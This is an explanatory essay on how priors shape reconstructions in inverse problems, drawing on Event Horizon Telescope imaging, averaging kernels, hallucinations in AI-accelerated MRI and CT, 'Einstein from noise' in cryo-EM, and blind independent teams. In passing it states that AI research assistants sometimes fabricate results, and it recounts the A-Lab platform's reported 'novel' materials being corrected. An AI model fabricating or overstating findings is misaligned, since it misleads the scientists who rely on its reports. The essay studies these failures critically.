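# Checking whether an AI-assisted scientific finding comes from the data or from the model's priors

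## How a reconstruction combines data with prior assumptions

An inverse problem is the task of working back from measurements to the object that produced them, when different objects could have produced the same measurements. Astronomers face one when they turn radio signals into a picture, radiologists when they turn a scanner's readings into an image of a slice through the body, and atmospheric scientists when they infer the temperature at each height from the radiation that reaches a satellite. Because the measurements alone do not determine the answer, the reconstruction also depends on an assumption about what the object probably looks like. If that assumption produces a striking feature, people can mistake it for a discovery. The same can happen with AI systems that analyse data and report findings, because their priors can also influence which conclusion they reach when the data allow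 more than one.

A forward model is the rule that gives the measurements a particular object would produce. Rodgers (2001), in the lecture notes *Atmospheric Remote Sensing*, writes it as y = F(x) + ε, where x is the object (a temperature profile, say, or an image), y is the list of measurements and ε is the noise. Computing y from x is usually easy, but working back from y may give many possible values of x. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, call the set of these candidates the feasible set. Its size depends on both the instrument and which objects are considered possible. The null space consists of the features of an object that can change without changing the measurements, so the instrument cannot distinguish two objects that differ only in those features, however low its noise.

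Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for combining data with assumptions. The prior, p(x), is the probability that a method gives to each object before it sees the data. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of the measurements if x were the true object, and it comes from the forward model and the noise. The posterior, p(x | y), is the range of answers left, with their probabilities, after one has combined prior and data:

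p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

The term p(y) is the same for every x and only makes the probabilities add up to one. *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors* (Feng, Bouman and Freeman, 2024) takes the logarithm of this rule, which turns the product into a sum: log posterior = log likelihood + log prior + a constant. An image's score then combines one number for how well it fits the data with another for how plausible it was beforehand. If two images fit the data equally well, any difference in their scores comes from the prior.

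### Sparse sampling at the Event Horizon Telescope

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio dishes on several continents that observes the surroundings of very large black holes at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres. Its best-known image, of the black hole in the galaxy M87, shows a bright ring about 40 microarcseconds across (there are 3.6 billion microarcseconds in a degree). No dish in the network takes a picture of that ring. As the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019), in *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, explains, each pair of dishes yields a complex number called a visibility, which records how strongly one spatial frequency is present in the image. A spatial frequency is a pattern of stripes with a particular spacing and direction. In symbols,

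V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

where I is the brightness of the sky at position (x, y). The separation of the two dishes, as seen from the source and counted in wavelengths, fixes u and v. Dishes far apart pick up fine stripes and dishes close together pick up coarse ones.

If the EHT had measured every spatial frequency, one could invert this formula and recover the image exactly, but it measured very few. Seven stations at five sites observed M87 in April 2017, which makes at most 21 pairs at any moment, and the stations in two of those pairs are too close together to resolve the ring. The Earth's rotation adds coverage by moving each pair along part of an ellipse in (u, v), but each of the four nights gave only seven to 25 scans of a few minutes each.

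Calibration errors further reduce the information in the data. Every station adds its own errors to the phase and strength of the signal. Astronomers can cancel the phase errors by adding up the phases around a triangle of three stations. The sum is called a closure phase, and seven stations with 21 phases yield only 15 independent ones. Closure quantities, the combinations of measurements that cancel station errors, also contain no information about the total brightness of the source. Feng and colleagues used only closure quantities, so they had to add a separate term to their calculation to constrain the total brightness, and then rescaled the finished images to a brightness measured another way.

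So infinitely many images agree with the EHT's measurements, most of them nonsense to an astronomer's eye, and anyone who wants a single picture has to add something. Some of the additions are hard to object to. Brightness cannot be negative. The emission lies within a limited field of view, although the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration warns that a badly chosen field of view can itself create false structure. Other additions are closer to taste, such as a preference for smooth images or for images that are mostly dark. One family of methods, regularized maximum likelihood, writes these preferences into a formula and has the computer minimise

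J(I) = Σ α χ²(I) − Σ β S(I)

where each χ² measures misfit to one kind of data, each S rewards a property such as smoothness, and α and β are weights that the analyst picks. This is the log posterior with its sign reversed, or near enough; the results do not usually have a strict probabilistic meaning. An older method, CLEAN, builds the image out of point sources and contains no such formula, yet "the image is a collection of points" is an assumption too.

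In *Towards independent event horizon imaging of the supermassive black holes in M87*, Thyagarajan, Lai and colleagues (2026) note that a reconstruction can depend on choices such as the starting image, the regularisation strategy and the assumed field of view, and that different choices have led to images and interpretations that conflict with the published ones. The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration was aware of this risk and had four teams make their first images without seeing one another's work.

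The data still limit what the ring could be. The Collaboration also examined the visibilities before making any image. Their strength falls to a deep minimum at a dish separation of about 3.4 billion wavelengths, rises, and falls to another minimum at about 8.3 billion. Between the minima, the strengths at the peak depend only weakly on direction, which suggests some symmetry in the source, while nonzero closure phases point to some asymmetry. These features were measured at the sampled frequencies, so an image that doesn't reproduce them doesn't fit the data, whatever the prior. The prior is a concern only for what the sampled frequencies leave undetermined, which is easier to see in a much smaller problem.

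### Two pixels and one measurement

Suppose an image has two pixels, left and right, and an instrument measures only their sum. The reading is 10, with a standard error of 1. The null space is the difference between the pixels, because adding any amount to the left pixel and subtracting the same amount from the right one doesn't change the expected reading. A rule against negative brightness would exclude (15, −5) but still allow everything between (10, 0) and (0, 10).

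Two analysts now reconstruct the picture using different priors. The left-bright prior has mean (8, 2) and the right-bright prior has mean (2, 8). Both give each pixel a standard deviation of 3, with no correlation between the pixels. Both predict a sum of 10, which matches the instrument's reading, so they fit the data equally well. The left-bright prior yields the picture (8, 2) and the right-bright prior yields (2, 8). The analysts therefore report a bright source on opposite sides, though neither made an arithmetic error.

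The measurement reduces the uncertainty in the sum but not in the difference. Before the measurement, each has a variance of 9 + 9 = 18, or a standard deviation of 4.24. For linear problems with Gaussian errors, Bayes' rule reduces to an average in which each source of information is weighted by one over its variance. For the sum, the measurement has a weight of 1 and the prior 1/18, so the variance falls to 18/19 and the standard deviation to 0.97. The standard deviation of the difference stays at 4.24. If the reading had been 13, the left-bright prior would have given (9.42, 3.42), a brighter picture with the same gap of 6 between the pixels.

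Someone who looked only at each pixel's error bar could miss this. Each pixel's standard deviation falls from 3 to 2.18, so the data have reduced the uncertainty in each pixel's brightness. But the two errors are now strongly linked (if the left pixel is too bright, the right one is almost certainly too dim), and the data provide no information about which pixel is brighter.

A tighter prior makes the problem worse. If each pixel has a prior standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 3, the difference comes out as 6 with a standard deviation of 0.71. No instrument measured this difference, so its standard deviation is unchanged from the prior, yet the result looks like a firm detection at more than eight standard deviations from zero.

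The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) data on the galaxy M87 have a similar problem. Pairs of neighbouring dishes measure the total brightness of the galaxy's core, about 1.2 janskys (a unit of radio brightness), but not how much of it comes from the compact region around the black hole. Widely separated pairs respond only to the compact region, and there is a wide gap between the short and long separations. The EHT Collaboration estimated the compact region's brightness at 0.66 janskys, with a 95% range of 0.56 to 0.82, using observations at other wavelengths and what it called "rigid assumptions" about the stations. It treated this estimate as a guide and did not force its images to match it.

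### The averaging kernel

Atmospheric scientists have a tool that separates the contribution of the data from that of the prior. Rodgers (1990), in *Characterization and Error Analysis of Profiles Retrieved From Remote Sounding Measurements*, studied how satellite instruments recover the amount of a gas at each height, and showed that for a linear problem the result always has the form

estimate = A × truth + (I − A) × prior mean + noise

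Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The matrix A describes how the estimate changes when the truth changes. Rodgers calls its rows averaging kernels, a term from the geophysicists Backus and Gilbert, and people now often use the term for the whole matrix. If A equals I, any change in the truth appears in full in the estimate, and the prior has no effect. If A is zero, the estimate is the prior mean plus noise.

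In the two-pixel case with the looser prior, every entry of A is 9/19. Suppose the truth is (2, 8) and the analyst uses the left-bright prior, (8, 2). The data contribute A times the truth, which is (4.74, 4.74) and reflects the total but splits it evenly between the pixels. The prior contributes (I − A) times (8, 2), which is (3.26, −2.74). Their sum is the estimate, (8, 2), which fits the data perfectly but is the mirror image of the truth, because all of its contrast came from the prior.

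The entries of A are hard to interpret individually, so Rodgers breaks the matrix into its eigenvectors, patterns that A only rescales. Each pattern's eigenvalue is the fraction of it that comes from the truth, and the rest comes from the prior. The two patterns here are the sum, with eigenvalue 18/19, and the difference, with eigenvalue 0.

| | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 3 per pixel: uncertainty before → after | 4.24 → 0.97 | 4.24 → 4.24 |
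| Share of the estimate that comes from the truth | 18/19 | 0 |
| Prior of 0.5 per pixel: uncertainty before → after | 0.71 → 0.58 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| Share of the estimate that comes from the truth | 1/3 | 0 |

The tight prior shrinks every error bar in the table, but it also lowers the share of the sum that comes from the truth from about 95% to a third. A result can therefore have a small error bar without resting mostly on data. The averaging kernel reveals this, but the posterior's width alone does not.

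Rodgers analysed a simplified version of the ozone measurements made by an ultraviolet instrument on the Nimbus 7 satellite. Four patterns of ozone against height had eigenvalues close to 1, so the prior contributed almost nothing to them. Three or four more drew on both the data and the prior. Any finer structure came from the prior alone. Below about 20 kilometres, the recovered profile did not correspond well to the true ozone.

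Even when measurements far outnumber the unknowns, a reconstruction can depend heavily on the prior. In the lecture notes, Rodgers gives the example of a carbon monoxide profile at 30 heights, estimated from 894 measurements. The measurements overlap so heavily that they determine only about 2.5 independent quantities, and the prior has to supply the rest.

*A Systematic Retrieval Analysis of Secondary Eclipse Spectra I* (2013), which applies the same method to the atmospheres of planets around other stars, explains that the prior acts like an artificial set of data that the method relies on wherever the real data are too weak. If there are no real data on a quantity, its posterior is the same as its prior.

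The averaging kernel is exact only for linear problems. For nonlinear problems, it describes small changes around one particular solution. Its calculation also assumes that the forward model is correct. The kernel measures how much the prior contributed, but not whether the prior was right. Someone with strong independent grounds for expecting (8, 2) would do well to use them, as long as nobody later presents the contrast as something the instrument measured.

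### Priors that nobody wrote down

In the two-pixel example, the prior is two means and a standard deviation, which anyone can read and challenge. Many methods don't state their prior so explicitly. Rodgers argued that an ill-posed problem, one whose data do not fix a unique answer, always involves some implicit prior, because something has to fill the null space. Rodgers also suggested looking for this prior by finding an object that the method returns unchanged when given that object's own measurements.

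Modern imaging has made implicit priors much richer. A model gets a learned prior from training examples instead of a formula that someone wrote. The model is usually a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into images resembling its training set. The training set can be almost anything. Feng and colleagues used sets that included celebrity faces and simulated black holes, while Thyagarajan and colleagues trained mainly on small photographs of everyday things to avoid introducing expectations about astronomical objects.

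A learned prior can capture detail that no hand-written smoothness rule could, but its assumptions are hard to inspect. Wang and Bouman (2026) observe in *When the Prior Is Wrong* that when a prior is a formula, one can usually vary a few parameters and see how the posterior changes. A learned prior's assumptions are implicit in a large collection of training images, and crude attempts to loosen them can produce images that don't resemble anything real. Even with more careful changes, researchers can use the data to check whether the altered prior fits the measurements better, but not whether its changes in the null space, the unmeasured part of the image, are physically right.

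A diffusion model used for imaging is, at least approximately, a probability distribution, so one can draw sample images from it and estimate how probable it makes any given image. The prior of an AI research assistant is harder to examine. Such an assistant is an agent, built on a language model (a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next), that analyses data, runs code and reports findings with some autonomy. Given a dataset and a question, it may choose which records to exclude, which statistical model to fit and which result to put first. Its training has made it more inclined to some of these choices, and to some conclusions, than to others. People reasonably call this disposition a prior, but there is no written distribution to consult.

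The disposition also doesn't behave quite as a prior should. Under Bayes' rule, the prior loses its influence wherever the data are decisive. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (Zhang, Veselovsky and McCoy, 2025) examined tasks such as counting and forming acronyms, where the input completely determines the answer. It found that the probabilities the models had learned for sequences of text still influenced their responses. In the two-pixel example, this would be a prior shifting the estimated sum even after the sum had been measured exactly.

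A model may not have one stable set of expectations. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested a basic requirement of Bayesian prediction, that a forecaster who imagines more data arriving should not expect the forecast to drift in a known direction. The models of the time mostly met this requirement over short runs of yes-or-no outcomes but violated it over longer ones, and most also violated it on numerical data. Newer models do better within a single conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities modern reasoning models give in one conversation generally obey the basic rules of probability, but those collected from separate conversations often do not. For example, the probabilities of exclusive alternatives may fail to add up to one, or two descriptions of the same event may get different probabilities.

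Smolin and Wilder (2026) conclude in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that highly capable models hold beliefs, in the sense that attributing beliefs to them helps to predict their outputs. Because an observer has to infer those beliefs from behaviour, nobody can check an assistant by changing a value in its prior from 3 to 0.5. An observer can still use a test that Rodgers recommended for retrieval methods too complicated to analyse on paper, which is to make a small known change in the truth, run the whole procedure, and examine the result. A single run is less informative for an assistant than for a satellite retrieval with fixed settings, because the retrieval will respond the same way each time, while the assistant's response may change if someone rewords the question or starts a new conversation.

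## When a result counts as invented by the model

A prior influences almost every reconstruction, so its influence alone cannot make a result an invention. The analyst with the left-bright prior, who reported (8, 2) from a total of 10, would have done the same calculation whether the true picture was (8, 2) or (2, 8). A definition of hallucination has to separate those two cases and exclude the ordinary errors that every instrument makes.

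*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for content in an image to count as invented. The reconstruction procedure must have introduced or greatly amplified the content. The content must look meaningful, unlike random noise. It must also be unfaithful to the particular object the instrument measured. In one of the paper's examples, a diffusion method sharpened a blurred photograph of a face and added part of a pair of glasses.

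A viewer can often spot visible artefacts from the image alone, but plausible false detail looks reasonable until someone compares it with the original. Plausible false detail is the bigger worry in medicine. Iagaru and colleagues reproduce brain scans of two patients from a clinical evaluation of an AI method for faster MRI. The AI-processed images looked slightly better than the standard ones and had less noise, but they also had new marks in the temporal lobes that a radiologist could have taken for disease. Other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. In that evaluation, 94.5% of the accelerated sequences had good or fair image quality, and 84.8% had new artefacts.

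Many diffusion methods alternate between two steps. The prior step moves the image towards what the training set makes likely, and the measurement step moves it towards agreement with the measurements. Jin and colleagues trace hallucinations to the prior step. If that step adds a detail that the measurements barely constrain, the measurement step does little to remove it.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of hallucination. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) count a feature as hallucinated when its true value falls outside an error range calibrated for the model's prediction, so a false detail with a wide enough range does not count. They also found that models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they hallucinate. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count the removal of a real structure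 as well as the addition of a false one. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure different things. In what follows, a hallucination is meaningful-looking structure that the method supplied, that the measurements do not support and that the true object lacks.

Several other errors can look similar. Noise is random and usually resembles nothing in particular. Blur removes detail without adding any. Instrument artefacts come from the measurement itself. For example, a metal implant leaves streaks across a CT scan (an X-ray image of a slice through the body), which doctors can often recognise. Overfitting means a method has treated the noise in one dataset as signal, so the false structure fits those data well but should not reappear in a fresh measurement. Fabricated data are false measurements, whereas a hallucination can be calculated honestly from real ones. AI research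 assistants sometimes fabricate results too, which is a different fault from relying too heavily on a prior.

### False details and unsupported details

A detail is false if the object doesn't have it, but unsupported if the measurements would have been the same, within noise, without it.

A detail can be true even when the data don't support it. Suppose a scan is too coarse to show a small artery, and a method trained on healthy people draws one in. Most patients have the artery, so the picture is usually right. But a doctor who ordered the scan to find out whether the artery was blocked can't learn that from the picture, because the method would have drawn the artery either way. The data can also support a false detail, as when a faulty detector records a bright spot and the reconstruction includes it.

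Jin and colleagues define plausible false detail somewhat inconsistently. They introduce it as detail that the measurements do not support, but later describe it as detail that is inconsistent with the true image, and they test for it by comparing reconstructions with originals. The difference hardly matters on a benchmark, where the originals are on file, but it matters a great deal in research, where nobody has the original. A scientist can often show that a feature is unsupported, but usually needs another kind of measurement to show that it is false.

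### Errors that no method can avoid

Some of the error comes from the measurement, and no improvement in the method will remove it. Suppose that two realistic objects, x and x′, could both have produced the reading y. A method receives only y, so it returns the same answer z whichever object is real. The distances between the three must satisfy

‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖

so for at least one of the two objects, the error is at least half the distance between them. The diameter of the feasible set (the realistic objects that fit the reading) is the distance between its two most different members. No method can guarantee an error smaller than half that diameter.

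In the two-pixel problem, if the reading is exactly 10 and brightness can't be negative, the two most different possible pictures are (10, 0) and (0, 10). They are 14.1 apart, so no method can guarantee an error below 7.1. Returning the even picture, (5, 5), achieves that limit. But if only one pixel can be bright, as with a single star, the even picture is no longer realistic. A method that must return a realistic picture then has to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the wrong choice gives an error of 14.1, so requiring a realistic picture doubles the worst possible error.

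Earlier work established the half-diameter bound. Iagaru and colleagues also explain when the error takes the form of a specific false detail. They assume that noise is added to the measurement and is always smaller than a fixed size δ. They also assume that the method's outputs are realistic. Most of their results further assume that the outputs are consistent, meaning that applying the forward model to each output reproduces the actual measurement to within δ.

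A consistent method can hallucinate only details that are almost invisible to the instrument. Let x be the true object and x + d the false reconstruction. The measurement lies within δ of F(x), because the noise is no larger than that, and within δ of F(x + d), because the output is consistent. So the two can differ by no more than 2δ:

‖F(x + d) − F(x)‖ ≤ 2δ

This is also why an image can fit the data closely and still be wrong. The detail also can't be larger than the diameter of the feasible set, since the true image and the false one both belong to that set.

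The central theorem concerns methods that give confident answers. If a realistic and consistent method returns answers that differ from one another by no more than a given size, and that size is smaller than half the diameter, the feasible set contains at least one object to which the method would add a false detail at least that large. A realistic method whose answers barely change when the noise changes has the same problem, even if it is not consistent. Engineers often add noise during training to make a network steadier, but Iagaru and colleagues point out that this offers no protection against false details.

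The theorem guarantees that a bad case exists, but it doesn't show how often one occurs. It does not apply to a method that returns a wide range of answers, because the range does not specify a particular detail. A method that does specify one can improve on the limit only if the instrument measures more, or if someone has good grounds for narrowing the set of realistic objects. The theorem also assumes bounded noise, which is an idealisation because Gaussian noise has no maximum size.

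Iagaru and colleagues illustrated the limit with handwritten digits. They shrank the images from 28 pixels across to 12 and trained networks to restore them, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits missing from its training. No two digits in the dataset had exactly the same shrunken version, so there was no ambiguity for a prior to resolve. Adding noise made the measurements ambiguous, and hallucinations appeared, with more noise producing more of them. The network restored one 4, a digit it hadn't trained on, as a 9. In all 51 noisy versions of this case that the researchers examined, the output was closer to the 9 than to the 4.

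The same paper proposes two checks for when the true object is unknown. In the first, a researcher searches a large library of realistic objects for ones whose simulated measurements match the new measurement to within the noise, then compares the two most different matches. If one shows a tumour and the other doesn't, no method can tell from the measurement alone whether there is a tumour. The search may find no matches, which often happens with raw MRI data. And because the library is finite, the search can only underestimate the diameter, so finding only similar matches is weak evidence that the measurement settles the question.

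The other check tests a particular detail and works only with linear forward models. A radiologist who suspects that a method invented a cyst can take ordinary tissue from another image and blend it in over the cyst, keeping only the part of the change that lies in the null space. If the altered image looks realistic and no longer shows a cyst, the data cannot establish that the cyst is there. If it looks wrong, the measurements support the cyst. Both checks test whether the data support a detail, but neither can show whether the detail is real.

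### Comparing medical images patch by patch

When a better image of the same object exists, researchers can check for false detail directly. Kc and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration, developed sFRC (scanning Fourier ring correlation) to automate the comparison. A score for a whole image tends to miss a small false structure because everything around it is right, so sFRC compares the restored image with a reference image from a full scan, one small patch at a time. For each pair of patches, it measures agreement at each spatial frequency and finds the frequency at which agreement falls below a set level. If that frequency is below a cut-off, meaning that the patches differ even in fairly coarse detail, sFRC flags the restored patch as a possible hallucination. The researchers chose the cut-off for CT from examples they had labelled by hand, such as plaque-like spots and false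 indentations.

They tested sFRC on a network that increases the resolution of CT images fourfold. The network had been trained on smoothly processed scans of six patients. They used 188 images of another patient, divided into 12,032 patches. sFRC flagged 451 patches (3.7%) when the images were processed as smoothly as the training scans, and 787 (6.5%) when the processing was sharper. The network's errors included turning one loop of bowel into two and making some fat look like air. Radiologists look for air because even a little in the wrong place can be significant.

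A second network scored better on standard measures of image quality, but sFRC flagged more of its patches, 502 with smooth processing and 901 with sharp processing. Kc and colleagues suggest that the network may have hallucinated more or that sFRC may have raised more false alarms. They also ran sFRC on a total of 196 patches from four MRI scans, reconstructed from a third of the usual data. It flagged 43 patches from a neural network and 42 from a traditional method with a hand-written prior, so the problem is not limited to AI.

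However, these counts measure invention imperfectly. On the smooth CT images, sFRC flagged 37% of the patches from plain interpolation, about ten times the share it flagged from the network, although interpolation mostly blurs. sFRC responds to any mismatch in the chosen range of frequencies, whether a method has added a structure, erased one or smudged it. It also misses some hallucinations, though it may catch them in a neighbouring slice of the same scan. The CT counts all come from one patient, who also supplied the five images that the researchers used to set the cut-off. sFRC needs a full scan for comparison, so it can help test a method in advance but can't check images from a patient who has had only the fast scan.

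### Einstein from noise

Researchers use cryo-electron microscopy to work out a molecule's shape from pictures of many frozen copies. They keep the electron dose low to limit damage, so each picture is mostly noise. Each copy's position and orientation are also unknown. Researchers often align the pictures to a reference image, which represents their current idea of the molecule, and then average them.

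The reference image can appear in the average even when the pictures contain no molecule. Shatsky and colleagues demonstrated this in 2009 by aligning 1,000 images of pure noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein, whose face then appeared in the average. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reprints the result.

A two-pixel example shows why this happens. Suppose the reference is bright on the left and dark on the right, (1, −1), and each picture is two independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We align each picture by either leaving it alone or swapping its pixels, whichever matches the reference better. This always puts the larger number on the left. Without alignment, the pictures would average about (0, 0). With alignment, they average about (0.56, −0.56), because the larger of two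 such numbers is 0.56 on average. The aligned average is therefore the reference at roughly half strength, even though the pictures are pure noise.

More data makes the false result look more secure. The left pixel comes out at about 0.56 ± 0.08 with 100 pictures and 0.56 ± 0.01 with 10,000. An analyst who forgot about the alignment step would read the larger dataset as a detection at nearly 70 standard errors.

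Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, prove a similar result for signals of any length. An image can be described as a sum of striped patterns, one for each spatial frequency, and the phase of each pattern is the position of its stripes. As the number of noise pictures M grows, the phases in the average converge to those of the reference, with a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The phases determine where edges and outlines fall, so the face is recognisable. The strengths of the stripes need not match, so the copy is usually imperfect, although it approaches a scaled version of the reference as the number of pixels grows. These results assume a simple kind of random noise, but the average is also positively correlated with the reference for other kinds.

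Real microscopy involves rotations and flat views of a three-dimensional object. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) include both in a simplified model and find that averaging pure noise reproduces the reference, stretched or shrunk along its main directions. A faint real signal does not remove the effect. If the reference has enough independent structure, a weak signal of strength s changes the average only by an amount of order s², so a signal of strength 0.1 changes it by an amount on the order of 0.01. The model omits much of the real procedure, including the step in which software selects which specks in a micrograph to treat as molecules. That step can introduce a similar bias if the software selects specks because they resemble a reference.

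Einstein's face meets the definition of a hallucination, and it is also overfitting, because the alignment fits the noise. Unlike the unavoidable errors described earlier, it doesn't result from a null space. The procedure uses each picture twice, first to choose the alignment and then as evidence for the result, without correcting for that choice. Running the two-pixel version on artificial noise would show that noise alone gives 0.56.

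In 2013 researchers published a structure of an HIV molecule, and critics asked whether the pictures behind it contained any molecules. Once the data were public, *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* compared the pictures with artificial noise, aligning both to the final structure and to a version of it with the contrast reversed. The resolution estimates from the pictures and from the noise were almost indistinguishable, and both were consistent with the claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The paper concluded that the pictures held no information that could guide an alignment.

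Noise can appear to have a resolution because of the way microscopists measure resolution. They split the pictures into two halves, build a structure from each, and find the finest scale at which the two structures agree. The noise in the two halves should be unrelated, so any agreement should come from the molecule. Stewart and Grigorieff (2004), in *Noise bias in the refinement of structures derived from single particles*, explain that this reasoning often failed because laboratories usually aligned both halves to a single reference. This pulled the noise in both halves towards the same pattern and made the resolution look better than it was.

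The remedy is to refine the two halves separately. Each half gets its own reference, which the software updates using only the pictures in that half. Noise that builds up in one half then cannot spread to the other and be counted as agreement. However, in *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) describe a reluctance to use the two main safeguards against overfitting because they give lower resolution estimates.

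Separate refinement fails if both halves start from the same detailed reference. In the two-pixel example, an analyst could split 10,000 noise pictures into two halves and align each half separately to (1, −1). Both halves would give about (0.56, −0.56) and so would agree almost perfectly. Laboratories can reduce this risk by starting from a heavily blurred reference, which has no fine detail to pass on, though the coarse features can still come from the reference.

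### The A-Lab's new materials

The definition is harder to apply when the output is a claim instead of an image. A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to make inorganic powders and machine learning to help plan the experiments and interpret the results. Its developers presented it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) and, according to Chemistry World, said it had produced 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

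A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks. Inferring the crystal from these peaks is an inverse problem, and different arrangements of atoms or different mixtures can produce similar patterns. Critics, including the chemist Robert Palgrave, argued that the automated analysis had misidentified known materials. A published critique concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

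Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied with further evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published a correction in *Nature*. They had analysed the diffraction patterns again by hand and judged that the platform had reached the right conclusion for 36 of its 40 reported successes. They removed the other four from the total because diffraction alone was inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that they had used "novel" to mean new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. The article's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel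 materials".

The dispute involves two claims. The first is that A-Lab made the compounds it set out to make. For the four inconclusive cases, that claim is unsupported but not necessarily false. The second is that the compounds were new. No diffraction pattern could have shown that, because novelty depends on what other chemists have already made. A compound missing from the platform's training data could still have been known to chemists, but the original article let readers assume it was not. That error came as much from the people who wrote the article as from the model.

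The correction mostly supports A-Lab's identification of the compounds over its critics' objections. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, which makes it more credible. But the original team carried it out, and they already knew which answer the platform had given for each sample.

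## Independent teams working blind

The recheck of the A-Lab's diffraction patterns would have been more informative if the people doing it hadn't known the first answer and had worked differently. Scientists call many such arrangements "independent", a word that covers three different safeguards.

Blindness to other teams means that several groups analyse the same data without seeing one another's results. This stops them from adjusting their work to match one another's, but each group can still steer towards the answer it expects. Blindness to the answer prevents this. A colleague hides part of the data, or adds a secret number to the quantity being measured, and reveals it only after the analysts have settled every step. An analyst who hopes for a diameter of 42 can't steer towards it without knowing how far the displayed value has been shifted. Independence of method means that the analyses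 rest on different assumptions, so a flaw in one need not affect the others.

A project can have one of these safeguards without the rest. If a hundred analysts solve the two-pixel problem in separate rooms, all using the left-bright prior, each will report that the left pixel is brighter by 6. The hundred reports contain no more information than one, even though nobody copied anyone else.

### Four teams and one night of data

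The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration had particular reason to worry that its imaging experts might persuade one another of a result. Its array had few sites, nobody had made an image with such a network at this wavelength, and no picture of a black hole on this scale existed for comparison. The collaboration therefore divided them into four teams for its first images of M87.

The teams could not discuss their images with one another. They could not even discuss which telescopes seemed to have produced poor data, because that might influence the imaging. Otherwise each team processed the data as it liked. Teams 1 and 2 concentrated on regularized maximum likelihood, and Teams 3 and 4 mainly used CLEAN, the older method that builds an image out of points. All four worked for seven weeks on an early version of the data from one night, 11 April 2017, then uploaded their images to a website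 that compared them automatically.

Every image showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south. The images differed in the ring's thickness, its brightness and the way the light varied around it. Some of these differences came from the teams' assumptions about the total brightness of the compact region. Team 1 used 0.94 janskys, while the others used 0.42 or 0.43. The images also fitted the data unevenly. Their misfit scores for the closure phases ranged from 1.1 to 5.4, where a good image should score about 1. These scores were calculated on the version of the data that the Collaboration later released, without allowing for systematic errors.

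The teams were blind to one another and used two families of methods between them, but they knew which galaxy they were looking at and what theory predicted. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, consider a stricter design in which one team unknowingly receives synthetic data. They add that this might have wasted the astronomers' time, since a trained astronomer could spot signs of a ring in the visibilities before anyone made an image. After comparing the four images, the Collaboration stopped using separate teams and chose its final settings by testing three imaging programs on synthetic data.

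### What the agreement is worth

The argument from the four teams to a real ring has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Four teams that had no contact with one another all found a ring.
2. If M87 had no ring, they probably would not all have found one.
3. So M87 probably has a ring.

The teams' agreement is undisputed, but the second premise is questionable because the teams had a good deal in common. They used the same measurements, so they were all missing the same spatial frequencies, and a faulty telescope or a calibration error could have misled all of them. Doboszewski and Elder add that members of different teams might have made similar choices without talking if they had similar training and careers.

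They also shared an expectation. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, general relativity predicts a dark shadow with a diameter of

6√3 GM / (c²D)

where G is the gravitational constant, M the black hole's mass, c the speed of light and D its distance. Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87\**, give two earlier estimates of the mass. The motions of stars implied 6.6 billion times the mass of the Sun, which makes the shadow about 40 microarcseconds across. The motions of gas implied 3.5 billion, which makes it about 21. Theory therefore left room for a much smaller ring than the one the teams found, although the array would have struggled to resolve it. But smaller versions of the array had already detected something about 40 microarcseconds wide in 2009 and 2012, so a team had more than theory to make it expect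 that size.

Statisticians have a formula for how much this kind of sharing costs. Suppose n teams measure the ring's diameter. Each team's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two teams have correlation r. The average of their results then has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

while the average from m fully independent teams has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

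With r = 0.5, four teams are equivalent to m = 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent teams. Recruiting more hardly helps, because a hundred teams with the same correlation are equivalent to 1.98, and the limit for any number of teams is 1/r, which here is 2. Nobody has measured r for the EHT's teams, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

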